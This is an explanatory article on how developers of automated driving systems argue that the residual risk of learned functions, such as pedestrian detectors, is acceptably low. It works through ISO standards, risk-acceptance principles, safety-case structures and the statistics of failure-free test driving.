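# Can the residual risk of learned driving functions be argued low enough without testing every driving situation?

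## Residual risk, learned driving functions and the level of risk that counts as acceptable

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, software and actuators that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Engineers write some of its software as rules and equations and train other parts on data. A trained part is called a learned driving function, whether it detects pedestrians, chooses a path or does the whole driving task. Developers limit the system to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed it for. Even inside that domain, nobody can test every situation that public roads will produce, and every learned function makes some errors. Developers who want to release the system therefore have to argue that the remaining risk is small enough. A safety case is such an argument, written down with its evidence and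 assumptions. In 2017, Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof and Christian Heinzemann proposed building one for learned functions from first principles.

### A pedestrian detector and its missing specification

A function that finds pedestrians in camera images takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each marking a place where the model has detected a person. To build it, developers collect a large number of street images and pay people to draw boxes around the pedestrians. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its boxes agree closely with the hand-drawn ones. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standards body ISO uses this property to define an AI model, as one that computes its outputs "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

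Safety engineers normally refine a requirement into a design and the design into code, checking each step against the one before. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that a learned component interrupts this process. Engineers can still write a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and careful requirements for the data, but between the two, the training set replaces the specification, and a training set is always incomplete. If it contains nobody pushing a wheelchair through snow, nothing in the development record specifies what the detector should output for that person. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever write the full specification, because people seem to grasp a category like "pedestrian" partly through examples. Rules capture only parts of it, such as a maximum height of nine feet.

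Dangerous cases tend to be rare, so a training set that mirrors ordinary traffic contains few of them. A retrained model may also be very different internally from its predecessor, which makes it hard to reuse an old safety assessment.

Some errors will remain whatever the developers do. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. They give the simple example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. No current perception system does this every time. Intensive testing will always find violations, and improving the system makes them rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Developers therefore have to put a number on the miss rate and judge whether it is low enough, whereas they could fix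 an ordinary software bug.

Nolte and colleagues caution against blaming all of this on machine learning. The model's opacity and its sensitivity to small changes in the input are specific to learned functions. The open world would also be a problem for a detector written entirely by hand, because it would encounter streets its developers never imagined.

### Broken parts, programming faults and functional insufficiencies

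A pedestrian detector can contribute to a crash because of a hardware failure, such as a broken image chip in the camera, or a programming fault, such as mixing up two coordinate systems. It can also contribute when all the hardware works and the code runs as its author intended, but the detector misses a man in dark clothes crossing in the rain. This last case is a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in what the system was specified to do or is able to do.

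ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers broken hardware and programming faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could, and how easily a driver could avert the harm. These grades determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous methods. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the grade for driver control becomes doubtful when there is no driver. A larger gap is that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is itself safe. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with potholes. If nobody specified that the car should slow for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no safety requirement for it.

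ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), fills that gap by covering hazardous behaviour in systems that may have no faults, with machine learning as a particular concern. It divides functional insufficiencies into gaps in the specification, such as an unusual road sign that nobody included, and limits of technical performance, such as the range of a sensor. An insufficiency can have no effect for years, and leads to hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, which is a specific circumstance on the road. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign caused the mistake. Someone is hurt only if the scenario also includes another factor, such as a lorry following too closely.

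ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) adapts the older standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, with guidance on data sets, safety requirements, testing and monitoring in service. ISO concedes in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology moves too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk, so each project has to make its own argument. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for starting at the point where somebody has already converted a risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component. In their view, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to do that for a car whose driver is not watching the road.

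### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario is a description of how a traffic situation unfolds, anything from a sentence in words down to exact positions and speeds. ISO 21448 sorts all scenarios relevant to a system by whether its developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the pedestrian detector the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
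|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show reliable detection | A man in dark clothes crosses at night in rain, and tests show frequent misses |
| **Unknown** | A stilt-walker crosses; nobody thought of this, and the detector copes | Someone carries a large mirror across the road; nobody thought of this, and the detector outputs nothing |

The developers' job is to shrink the right-hand column. Once they discover the mirror, it moves up from unknown to known, and it moves left if they then improve the detector or keep the car away from such places. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what ISO 21448 requires for each row. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios, which requires knowing how often those scenarios occur. For unknown ones,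 they must show by statistical testing, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk meets the limit they have set.

The areas in this picture represent numbers of scenarios, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. They don't measure risk, so it is easy to misread changes in their size as progress in reducing it. A team could fix a thousand rare cases and remove less risk than it would by fixing one that happens every evening.

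Triggering conditions and scenarios often occur together, so multiplying their frequencies can understate how often they coincide. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on 2 per cent of drives, and children cross in front of the car on 2 per cent. Multiplying the two suggests that both happen on 0.04 per cent of drives, but the true figure will be higher if school starts at sunrise. ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence whenever they use the rarity of a scenario to argue that risk is low.

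### What residual risk means

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Residual risk is the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures", a definition that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) quotes from ISO 26262. These measures include redundant sensors, fixes and restrictions on where the car may drive. Nolte and colleagues argue that residual risk can never reach zero, because at least the uncertainty about the open world remains.

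The same vocabulary defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, and a risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". So measurement alone cannot establish that a car is safe. Someone must also make the moral judgement, and ISO does not specify who. Under UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case makes much of that judgement by defining what acceptable means, and then argues that the vehicle achieves it.

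The total also depends on which harms it includes. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury to people, while UL 4600 adds damage to property, animals and the environment. Koopman and Widen think the narrower definition misses much of what has gone wrong on the road. Emergency crews in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. Nobody definitively traced an injury to any of these cases, so a residual risk expressed in injuries per hour would leave them out, even though a delayed ambulance matters.

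Betschinske and colleagues separate two quantities that both go by the name of risk. Microscopic risk is the risk in a single scenario. Macroscopic risk is the average over all driving, for example the number of fatal accidents per hour across a fleet. For scenarios that come and go quickly, like a pedestrian stepping out, Werling and colleagues connect the two with a product:

injury rate = (scenarios per hour) × (probability of hazardous behaviour) × (probability of a collision) × (probability of injury)

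Each probability is conditional on the step before it. In an example with made-up values, a person steps into the car's lane once in 10,000 hours. The detector reports the person too late in one such encounter in 1,000, half of the late reports end in a collision, and one collision in five causes severe injury or death. The microscopic risk is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one severe injury or death per 10,000 encounters. Multiplying this by the frequency of encounters gives the scenario's contribution to the macroscopic risk, which is 10⁻⁸ severe injuries or deaths per hour. The total macroscopic risk is the sum of the contributions from all scenarios.

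If the same car drives in a district where people step into the lane a hundred times as often, its microscopic risk in that situation stays the same, but the situation contributes a hundred times as much to the average risk. A residual risk figure therefore holds only for a stated operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs where the system is used.

### Ways to set the limit

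An acceptance criterion sets how much residual risk is acceptable. It can be qualitative, but for driving it is usually a rate of harm per hour or per kilometre. Developers then choose validation targets, which are results they can test for, such as a stated number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The 2026 paper *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends giving each hazard its own criterion and target, tied to the scenarios that can cause that hazard.

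Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that ISO 21448 offers for justifying a criterion. One of them, positive risk balance, dominates public debate. It requires the automated system to cause less harm on average than human drivers do. Simon Burton's essay *How safe is safe enough?* (University of York, 2020) traces its use in this field to an ethics report for the German transport ministry, which accepted that a system might do slightly worse than a person in some cases if the overall balance was positive. For this comparison, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate as the baseline and recommends figures for the same operational design domain, counting injuries as well as deaths. One could also compare the car only with sober, alert drivers, which sets a tougher limit.

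Werling and colleagues work through an example for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. They assume that people driving by hand in those conditions suffer 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours. These figures are invented for illustration, and the paper warns that its examples give up some realism for clarity. The human benchmark for severe injury or worse is

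(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one such injury in about 6.7 million hours of driving. (The worked example labels this level "slight injuries and higher", but the paper's own table defines it as severe or higher, and that is what the sum counts.) The same method gives 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for any injury and 10⁻⁸ for deaths. The automated system has to beat the human figure at every level, and by a safety factor greater than one. With a factor of two, its rate of severe or fatal injuries must stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and showing that by road testing alone would take an enormous distance.

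In this calculation, Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. This assumption deserves more attention than the one sentence the paper gives it. The human statistics must exclude such collisions too. Otherwise, the benchmark is too high and the limit too lenient.

The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. It works well for a new train on an old line. For cars, how the principle applies depends on what counts as the predecessor. Burton observes that this could be the average human driver, which makes GAMAB much like positive risk balance, or that an automated system could be seen as a new kind of technology that replaces nothing comparable.

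Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, developers must keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The best detector anyone can practicably build could still miss too many people, so ALARP needs a separate upper limit on risk. ALARP can also require a car to be more than just as safe as a human driver, for example if ordinary good engineering would make it five times safer.

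Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new technical system may add only a very small amount to the death rate that people already face. This limit does not depend on how well humans drive, so it can be much stricter than one based on accident statistics.

### A case where the principles disagree

Burton describes an automated driving system that is more likely than a human driver to misclassify construction workers on a motorway and hit them. Most stretches of motorway have no construction workers, so these collisions barely affect the average risk. But Burton expects that neither a court nor the public would tolerate them.

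Another invented example shows how the principles lead to different conclusions. Human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours, 5 of them to road workers. In the same number of hours, the automated system causes 70, 15 of them to road workers. With the automated system, road workers suffer 10 more injuries and everyone else suffers 90 fewer.

This system is acceptable under positive risk balance, even with a safety factor of two. It is acceptable under GAMAB if "overall" means the total, but not if each group of road users must be at least as well off as before. Under ALARP, the answer depends on what a remedy would cost. If, for example, more training images of people in reflective clothing would prevent most of the extra injuries for a modest sum, the developer may not release the car without them, however good the total is. If no affordable remedy exists, ALARP permits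 the 10 extra injuries. The result under minimum endogenous mortality may depend on whether the added deaths are averaged over the whole population or over road workers, a small group who bear all of the increase.

Koopman and Widen reject positive risk balance as a sole criterion, partly because it permits this kind of transfer of risk from one group to another. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The Tenderloin is also among the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which weakens this evidence, but the figure shows how a citywide average can hide differences between districts. US regulators have not historically relied on the net balance either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looks for patterns of harm that it can link to a defect or a behaviour, so a fleet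 with an excellent average could still face a recall over harm to road workers. Even the German ethics report combines a good average with two other requirements: accidents must be avoided as far as practically possible, and there must be no discrimination by personal characteristics.

The more defensible approach is to combine an average rate with separate limits for the groups and scenarios that the average hides. Burton would put a description of safe driving behaviour at the top of the safety case, with the statistics in support. Developers can also avoid the conflict by narrowing the operational design domain. The traffic-jam system in BMW's example hands control back to the driver before construction sites, which keeps it away from most road workers. But human drivers may also crash less often on the roads that remain, which would lower the benchmark the system has to beat to below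 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

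## The argument from first principles and the assumptions it states

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) proposes arguing safety from "first principles". This means starting from the system's safety goals and the setting it drives in, and working out what the learned function has to achieve. Following ISO 26262 remains a necessary part of the case, but it is not enough. The standard's software methods include coding guidelines and measures of how much code the tests have run, which reveal nothing useful when applied to the large arrays of numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour.

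The argument covers one kind of learned function, a neural network that finds objects in camera images so that the car can avoid hitting them. Developers train it before release, and it doesn't change on the road. The narrow task makes the argument easier to make. If one model did everything from camera image to steering, its safety requirement might be "avoid collisions with other vehicles", which is much harder to turn into a measurable performance target.

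### Claims, context and assumptions

The argument is laid out as a diagram in which each claim branches into the claims that support it, with context and assumptions attached at the side. The top claim, G1, is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detector is acceptable. Hardware and programming faults need a separate argument.

G1 depends on the context C1, which defines what the detector must do and how well. Without C1, there would be no standard for judging the detector insufficient. The paper leaves deriving these requirements to a safety case for the whole vehicle, and concedes that this is hard.

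Three assumptions come next:

- A1 concerns the operational profile, for example which objects appear on the road and how often.
- A2 concerns the inputs, for example that the camera has enough resolution to show a person 100 metres away.
- A3 is that the chosen type of model can reach the required performance, given the right settings and training data.

Engineers can check A2 with a camera and a measured stretch of road. A1 is harder to check because it requires statistics from real traffic, which differs between cities and seasons. A3 is an odd assumption because it comes close to what the developers are trying to show. If the detector keeps failing its tests, the developers can't easily tell whether it needs more data or whether A3 is false.

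In strategy S1, developers argue over the causes of functional insufficiencies. They list the known reasons why learned functions fall short and show that they have dealt with each one. The paper restates five causes as positive sub-claims. The failures in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Sub-claim | What has to be true | How it could fail in a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | Developers have defined the environment well, and the training data reflect it | Few training images show children running into the road, because staging such scenes is dangerous. The detector finds children too late |
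| G3 | The detector still works when the environment drifts away from the training data | Rental e-scooters arrive in the city after training, and the detector often misses their riders |
| G4 | The detector behaves uniformly within each critical class of situations | Two images of a man at the kerb differ by a pattern too faint for people to notice. The detector finds him in only one |
| G5 | Differences between the training computers and the car's computer do no harm | The car's software sharpens every image before detection, but the training images were unsharpened. Misses rise on every road |
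| G6 | The detector tolerates changes elsewhere in the vehicle | The manufacturer reuses the detector in a van with a higher camera, which shows nearby children from an unfamiliar angle |

G6 also requires each new version to handle every safety-relevant situation that the old one handled, even if the new version is better overall. A retrained detector that eliminates a thousand kinds of missed detection but introduces three new ones would not meet G6.

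As evidence, the paper suggests checks on training data coverage, methods for explaining the network's outputs, estimates of the network's uncertainty, tests, and runtime checks in the car. Some of this evidence requires assumptions beyond A1 to A3. For instance, developers who test on computer-generated images have to assume that the results also hold on real roads.

### A contract for the pedestrian detector

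Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommend giving each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. In their example, the detector must locate people from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a miss rate X3 and a false alarm rate X4. They give no values for X1 to X4, and each may vary with the car's speed or the time left before a collision. The contract's assumptions include that the car can brake in time for a person detected as close as 10 metres ahead, and that other parts of the system will catch enough of the detector's errors.

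*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The developers limited the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even for this small domain, the safety case needed 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

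SMIRK's detector must identify pedestrians up to 80 metres away with 93 per cent accuracy and locate them to within 50 centimetres. It may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false alarm per 1,000 images. These requirements apply when the radar reports an object that the car would reach in under four seconds.

The 80 metres fit the speed limit. At 70 km/h the car covers 19.4 metres per second, or 78 metres in four seconds. Whether that is enough depends on the brakes. Assume that the system needs half a second before it brakes, and that the brakes then slow the car by 8 m/s² on a dry road:

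stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

= 19.4 × 0.5 + 19.4² / (2 × 8) ≈ 33 metres.

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the required distance is 57 metres. A detector that reliably finds people at 50 metres therefore finds them early enough on the dry road but too late on the wet one.

The limit on false alarms depends just as much on the radar. SMIRK processes at least ten images per second, so one false alarm per 1,000 images would mean at least 36 an hour if the car acted on all of them. Borg and colleagues consider braking for a nonexistent object potentially fatal, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The limit makes sense only because the car ignores the detector unless the radar has also found something on a collision course. The same detector becomes more dangerous if the radar starts reporting objects that aren't there.

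A miss rate of 7 per cent looks alarming, but a driver is still present to brake, and a pedestrian normally appears in many images. SMIRK therefore has an additional requirement for sequences of five images. In 99 per cent of sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. Suppose that it misses 7 per cent of images, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely. The probability of two or more misses in five images is then

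1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042.

That is about 4 per cent of sequences, four times the permitted 1 per cent. To pass under this assumption, the detector could miss at most about 3 per cent of images. The calculation changes again if misses come in runs, so a single value for X3 is not enough to specify the car's requirements.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from a worked example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a general method for building safety cases for learned components, and then checked in simulation that it worked for SMIRK. They didn't calculate it from an acceptable number of injuries, which is reasonable for a demonstrator, but a real car needs that calculation. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in other proposals, which set out safety cases for detectors without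 an argument connecting the detector's performance to the vehicle's safety. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* also reports little systematic work on that connection.

A contract can also omit something important. SMIRK's developers required detection only of people in upright poses, so the detector could meet every requirement in its contract while the car runs over someone who has fallen. The fault would then be in C1.

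### Whether the sub-claims establish the top claim

John Rushby of the research institute SRI recommends using epistemology to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough to believe, and logic to judge whether the top claim follows from the claims beneath it.

Even if the evidence is perfect and G2 to G6 are all true, G1 doesn't follow without two further premises, which the 2017 argument doesn't state. The first is that the list includes every cause that contributes noticeably to the risk. The second is that the combined risk remaining from all the causes stays below the acceptance criterion.

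The gap is easier to see with numbers. The traffic-jam example in the previous section had a limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour. For simplicity, let the detector use up the whole limit, and suppose developers have reduced each of the five listed causes to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Then

total risk = 5 × 10⁻⁹ + risk from unlisted causes.

The five listed causes take up only a fifteenth of the limit. The detector is acceptable if the unlisted causes contribute less than 7 × 10⁻⁸, but evidence about the listed causes can't establish that. Further work on the listed causes would lower the total by only 5 × 10⁻⁹ even if it eliminated them.

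The list is probably incomplete. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) includes unreliable confidence values in its table of causes for a pedestrian detector. A detector might attach a confidence of 0.9 to detections that are correct only 70 per cent of the time, and the planning software might then rely on them too heavily. The 2017 paper discusses uncertainty estimates as a source of evidence, but none of its sub-claims covers estimates that are wrong.

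Labelling errors are another candidate. If the people who draw the boxes routinely skip pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars, the detector will learn to skip them too. A test set labelled the same way won't count these as misses. One could interpret G2 broadly enough to cover this, since such data arguably don't "reflect" the environment. But the more causes G2 has to cover, the less clear it is what evidence would show that it is true.

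Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann say that their example is not a comprehensive safety case. They also partly address the problem by measuring the detector's failures directly, since a test can expose a miss whether or not anyone listed its cause. This works if there are enough tests and they resemble the road closely enough, so it relies heavily on A1. They concede that test driving during development will never be enough on its own to show the required performance, and would combine it with scenario coverage, statistical extrapolation, simulation, component tests and observations from the field.

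They also concede that the evidence will require "entirely new verification techniques", and that someone will have to show that these techniques work. So the 2017 argument is better understood as a plan for a safety case. It gives no figure for acceptable risk, no threshold at which training data reflect the environment well enough, and no method for converting the evidence into an estimate of risk. A team might explain very well why its detector finds pedestrians and still not know how much this should lower its estimate of the miss rate.

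### The 2022 revision

Burton addressed some of these gaps in 2022. He wrote the contract as a formula, following earlier work by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019):

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i. Whenever the input satisfies the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantees G. No real detector manages this for every image, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

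P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the detector keeps its guarantees. Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the operational design domain, which puts the operational profile from A1 inside the formula. Burton says that nobody can ever characterise this distribution perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving, and that any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation.

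The condition applies only to inputs for which the assumptions hold. All others drop out of the calculation, and this can hide most of the risk. Suppose the detector breaks its guarantee once in 100,000 images when the assumptions hold. For one image in 1,000 an assumption is false, perhaps because dirt covers part of the lens, and then the detector breaks its guarantee one time in ten. The overall rate is

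0.999 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

or eleven times the rate in the safety case. Burton acknowledges that developers need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid on the road, but doesn't develop one in that paper.

He also replaces the flat list of causes with a causal chain. A cause such as missing training data creates an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition then turns the insufficiency into a wrong output, and the car may act unsafely if no later step catches the error. Engineers can follow the chain forwards from a suspected cause or backwards from an observed failure. Working backwards can uncover causes that nobody had listed, though only after they have produced a failure.

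Developers can support the argument by measuring the failure rate directly, testing for particular weaknesses in the model, adding runtime checks, or changing the design, for example by collecting better data. Burton wants a numerical target for each property developers test and for the share of errors that the runtime checks catch. These targets depend on one another. If runtime checks can filter out many false alarms but cannot reliably catch some kinds of miss, developers may have to accept more false alarms from the model to reduce misses.

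The status of A3 also changes. It was an assumption in 2017, but in 2022 Burton says that justifying that the chosen type of model can meet its requirements is an essential part of the safety argument. This is a clear improvement because somebody now has to produce evidence for A3.

Even when every target is met, the step from the targets to the actual failure rate remains inductive. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. He expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible unless developers demand less of the system, for instance by limiting the situations in which it operates. He also criticises safety researchers for publishing argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine learning researchers for improving individual properties of models without making clear whether the result would be safe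 enough.

### Causal models of the operating environment

A list of causes is also misleading when the causes affect one another. In an invented example, engineers want to know whether brightening the camera image would help the detector. Half of all driving is in sun and half in rain. In sun, 80 per cent of pedestrians appear bright, and the detector misses 3 per cent of the bright ones and 2 per cent of the dim ones. In rain, 20 per cent appear bright, and the detector misses 10 per cent of the bright ones and 9 per cent of the dim ones.

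Most bright pedestrians appear in sun, so the detector misses 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 per cent of them. It misses 7.6 per cent of dim pedestrians and 6 per cent of all pedestrians. Although the miss rate is lower for bright pedestrians, brightening every image would raise the overall rate to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 per cent, because it would not change the weather.

The 4.4 per cent applies to images that happen to be bright, whereas the 6.5 per cent would apply if engineers made all images bright. To calculate the effect of such a change, engineers need to know what causes what. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) records this knowledge as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and attaches probabilities to each effect. Its own example also involves brightness and weather. Engineers who mistake the correlation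 for a cause would choose high brightness, which raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while those who follow the causal analysis would choose medium brightness, which lowers it to 5.39 per cent. The differences are small and the data are invented.

Gansch and colleagues also compare their graph with a fault tree, an older kind of diagram that traces a failure back to basic events and assumes those events are independent. They model two sensors that back each other up, one impaired by hidden objects and the other by dense traffic. Dense traffic also hides objects, so the two conditions tend to occur together. The fault tree ranks hidden objects third among four conditions by their influence on missed detections. When the connection is included, hidden objects rank first. Part of their added influence comes from dense traffic, so fixing only the problem with hidden objects would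 reduce missed detections less than the new ranking suggests.

Structural causal models go further by giving a rule for calculating each variable from its direct causes and a random term. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026) propose using them to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form a computer can check. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why prediction isn't enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know how worsening visibility affects safety.

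A very small model of this kind could use the braking example from above. Visibility determines how far away the detector finds a person. Speed and road surface determine the stopping distance, and the car is safe as long as it can stop within the detection distance. Suppose fog cuts the detection distance to 40 metres. At 70 km/h the car still stops in time on a dry road, where it needs 33 metres, but not on a wet one, where it needs 57. The stopping-distance equation gives a maximum safe speed of 58 km/h on the wet road. This gives the engineers a speed requirement they can trace to the fog and the wet road. Damp weather often brings both, so the model also needs to include it as their common cause.

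In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of both the environment and the system, which they expect to support more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. This would be real progress on the incomplete list, because an engineer can go through every arrow in a causal graph that leads to a missed pedestrian and check that a requirement covers it.

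But the engineer can check only the arrows in the graph. If the weather is missing from the graph in the brightness example, the causal calculation gives a miss rate of 4.4 per cent for bright images, and brightening every image again seems advisable. Collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because 4.4 per cent is the true miss rate among bright images. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that better-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for missing variables or a wrong model structure. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and to use data for the probabilities, so the graph's completeness still depends on what the experts think to include.

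Burton and colleagues accept this limit. They think some uncertainty about the argument will inevitably remain because the environment and the system are so complex, and that developers should revise the argument repeatedly and be open about how strong it is. In the blog post *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton likewise writes that a perfect argument will never be possible at design time. He wants developers to keep monitoring the car in service for weaknesses they missed and for mistaken assumptions about the environment. He also wants them to place heavier safety demands on the learned function only as the evidence for it improves.

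## What failure-free driving distance can and cannot show

A long enough test on ordinary roads would also cover the causes missing from the developers' list. But the test would have to be very long, because serious injuries are rare even with human drivers.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose harmful events occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one event makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of events in t hours then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

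P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−λt). The developers want to show that λ is below the acceptance criterion A, so they ask how likely a test without any event would be if λ were A or higher. The answer is at most e^(−At). They then choose a small probability α, called the significance, and drive until e^(−At) has fallen to α:

t = −ln(α) / A.

The confidence of the test is 1 − α. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the cars must drive without an event for three times the average interval that the criterion allows between events. The traffic-jam example had a human benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. To show that a system is better than this, its developers need

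t = 3.0 / (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) ≈ 20 million hours.

A hundred cars running day and night drive for a total of 876,000 hours a year, so the test takes about 23 years, or 46 with a safety factor of two.

The benchmark in that example is invented, and real ones can be much easier to meet. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts 19,980 accidents on German motorways in 2019 that it classes as severe or fatal, over 252.8 billion kilometres. That is one per 12.7 million kilometres, and the rule requires three times that distance, or 38 million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a hundred cars could cover this in about five months. Testing against the rate of deaths takes longer. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that an average German driver causes a death at most once in 250 million kilometres, so the test would require 750 million kilometres, or more than eight years for the same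 hundred cars.

The required test time also depends on the confidence level, which ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe. Betschinske and colleagues give the level in ISO's example as 67 per cent, although their comparison with other levels fits 63. At 63 per cent confidence, −ln(α) is 1 and the 20 million hours fall to 6.7 million, but a car exactly at the limit would pass 37 per cent of the time.

### What a pass means

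A car whose risk is just high enough to be unacceptable would pass a test at 95 per cent confidence only 5 per cent of the time. That doesn't mean a car that passes is 95 per cent likely to be acceptable. If developers test 100 designs, of which 90 have this unacceptable risk and 10 practically never hurt anyone, on average about 4.5 of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones. Nearly a third of the designs that pass will then be bad.

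A car that is safer than the limit can still fail the test. A car twice as safe as the limit has a 22 per cent chance (e^(−1.5)) of completing the test without an event, and a car ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, a developer needs a car about 58 times as safe as the limit.

Developers can allow for some bad luck by permitting one event, but they have to decide this in advance, and the test then takes 31.6 million hours instead of 20 million. If they plan a zero-failure test and switch to the longer one only after an event, a car whose true event rate is exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say that a failed test must not be extended. The developers have to start again, and if the event was serious enough, they have to change the system first.

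### Routes, independence and software updates

The rule assumes that the test routes resemble the roads where people will use the car. Suppose the car causes severe injuries at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour in fog and never otherwise, and that 1 per cent of its driving is in fog. Its overall rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the traffic-jam benchmark. A representative test of 20 million hours would include 200,000 hours of fog and about six severe injuries. The probability of seeing none is 0.25 per cent, so the car would almost certainly fail even if nobody had thought about fog, but it would always pass if the test drivers avoided foggy days.

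Independence is doubtful when many cars drive in the same city, because on any given day they encounter the same weather and roadworks. A hundred hours from a hundred cars can therefore contain less information than the formula assumes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to cases where assessors doubt that successive miles are independent. Assessors can then avoid assuming independence outright, but they must quantify their doubt.

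The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the software stays the same. The 20 million hours are evidence about one version. After an update, λ may be different, and under the zero-failure rule the count goes back to zero. A December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point about weekly updates. To finish the traffic-jam test within a month, a developer would need about 27,000 cars running day and night, or about 119,000 to finish within a week. A fleet that large could finish before the software changes, but the shorter test would cover a narrower range of conditions, with no snow if it ran in June, for example.

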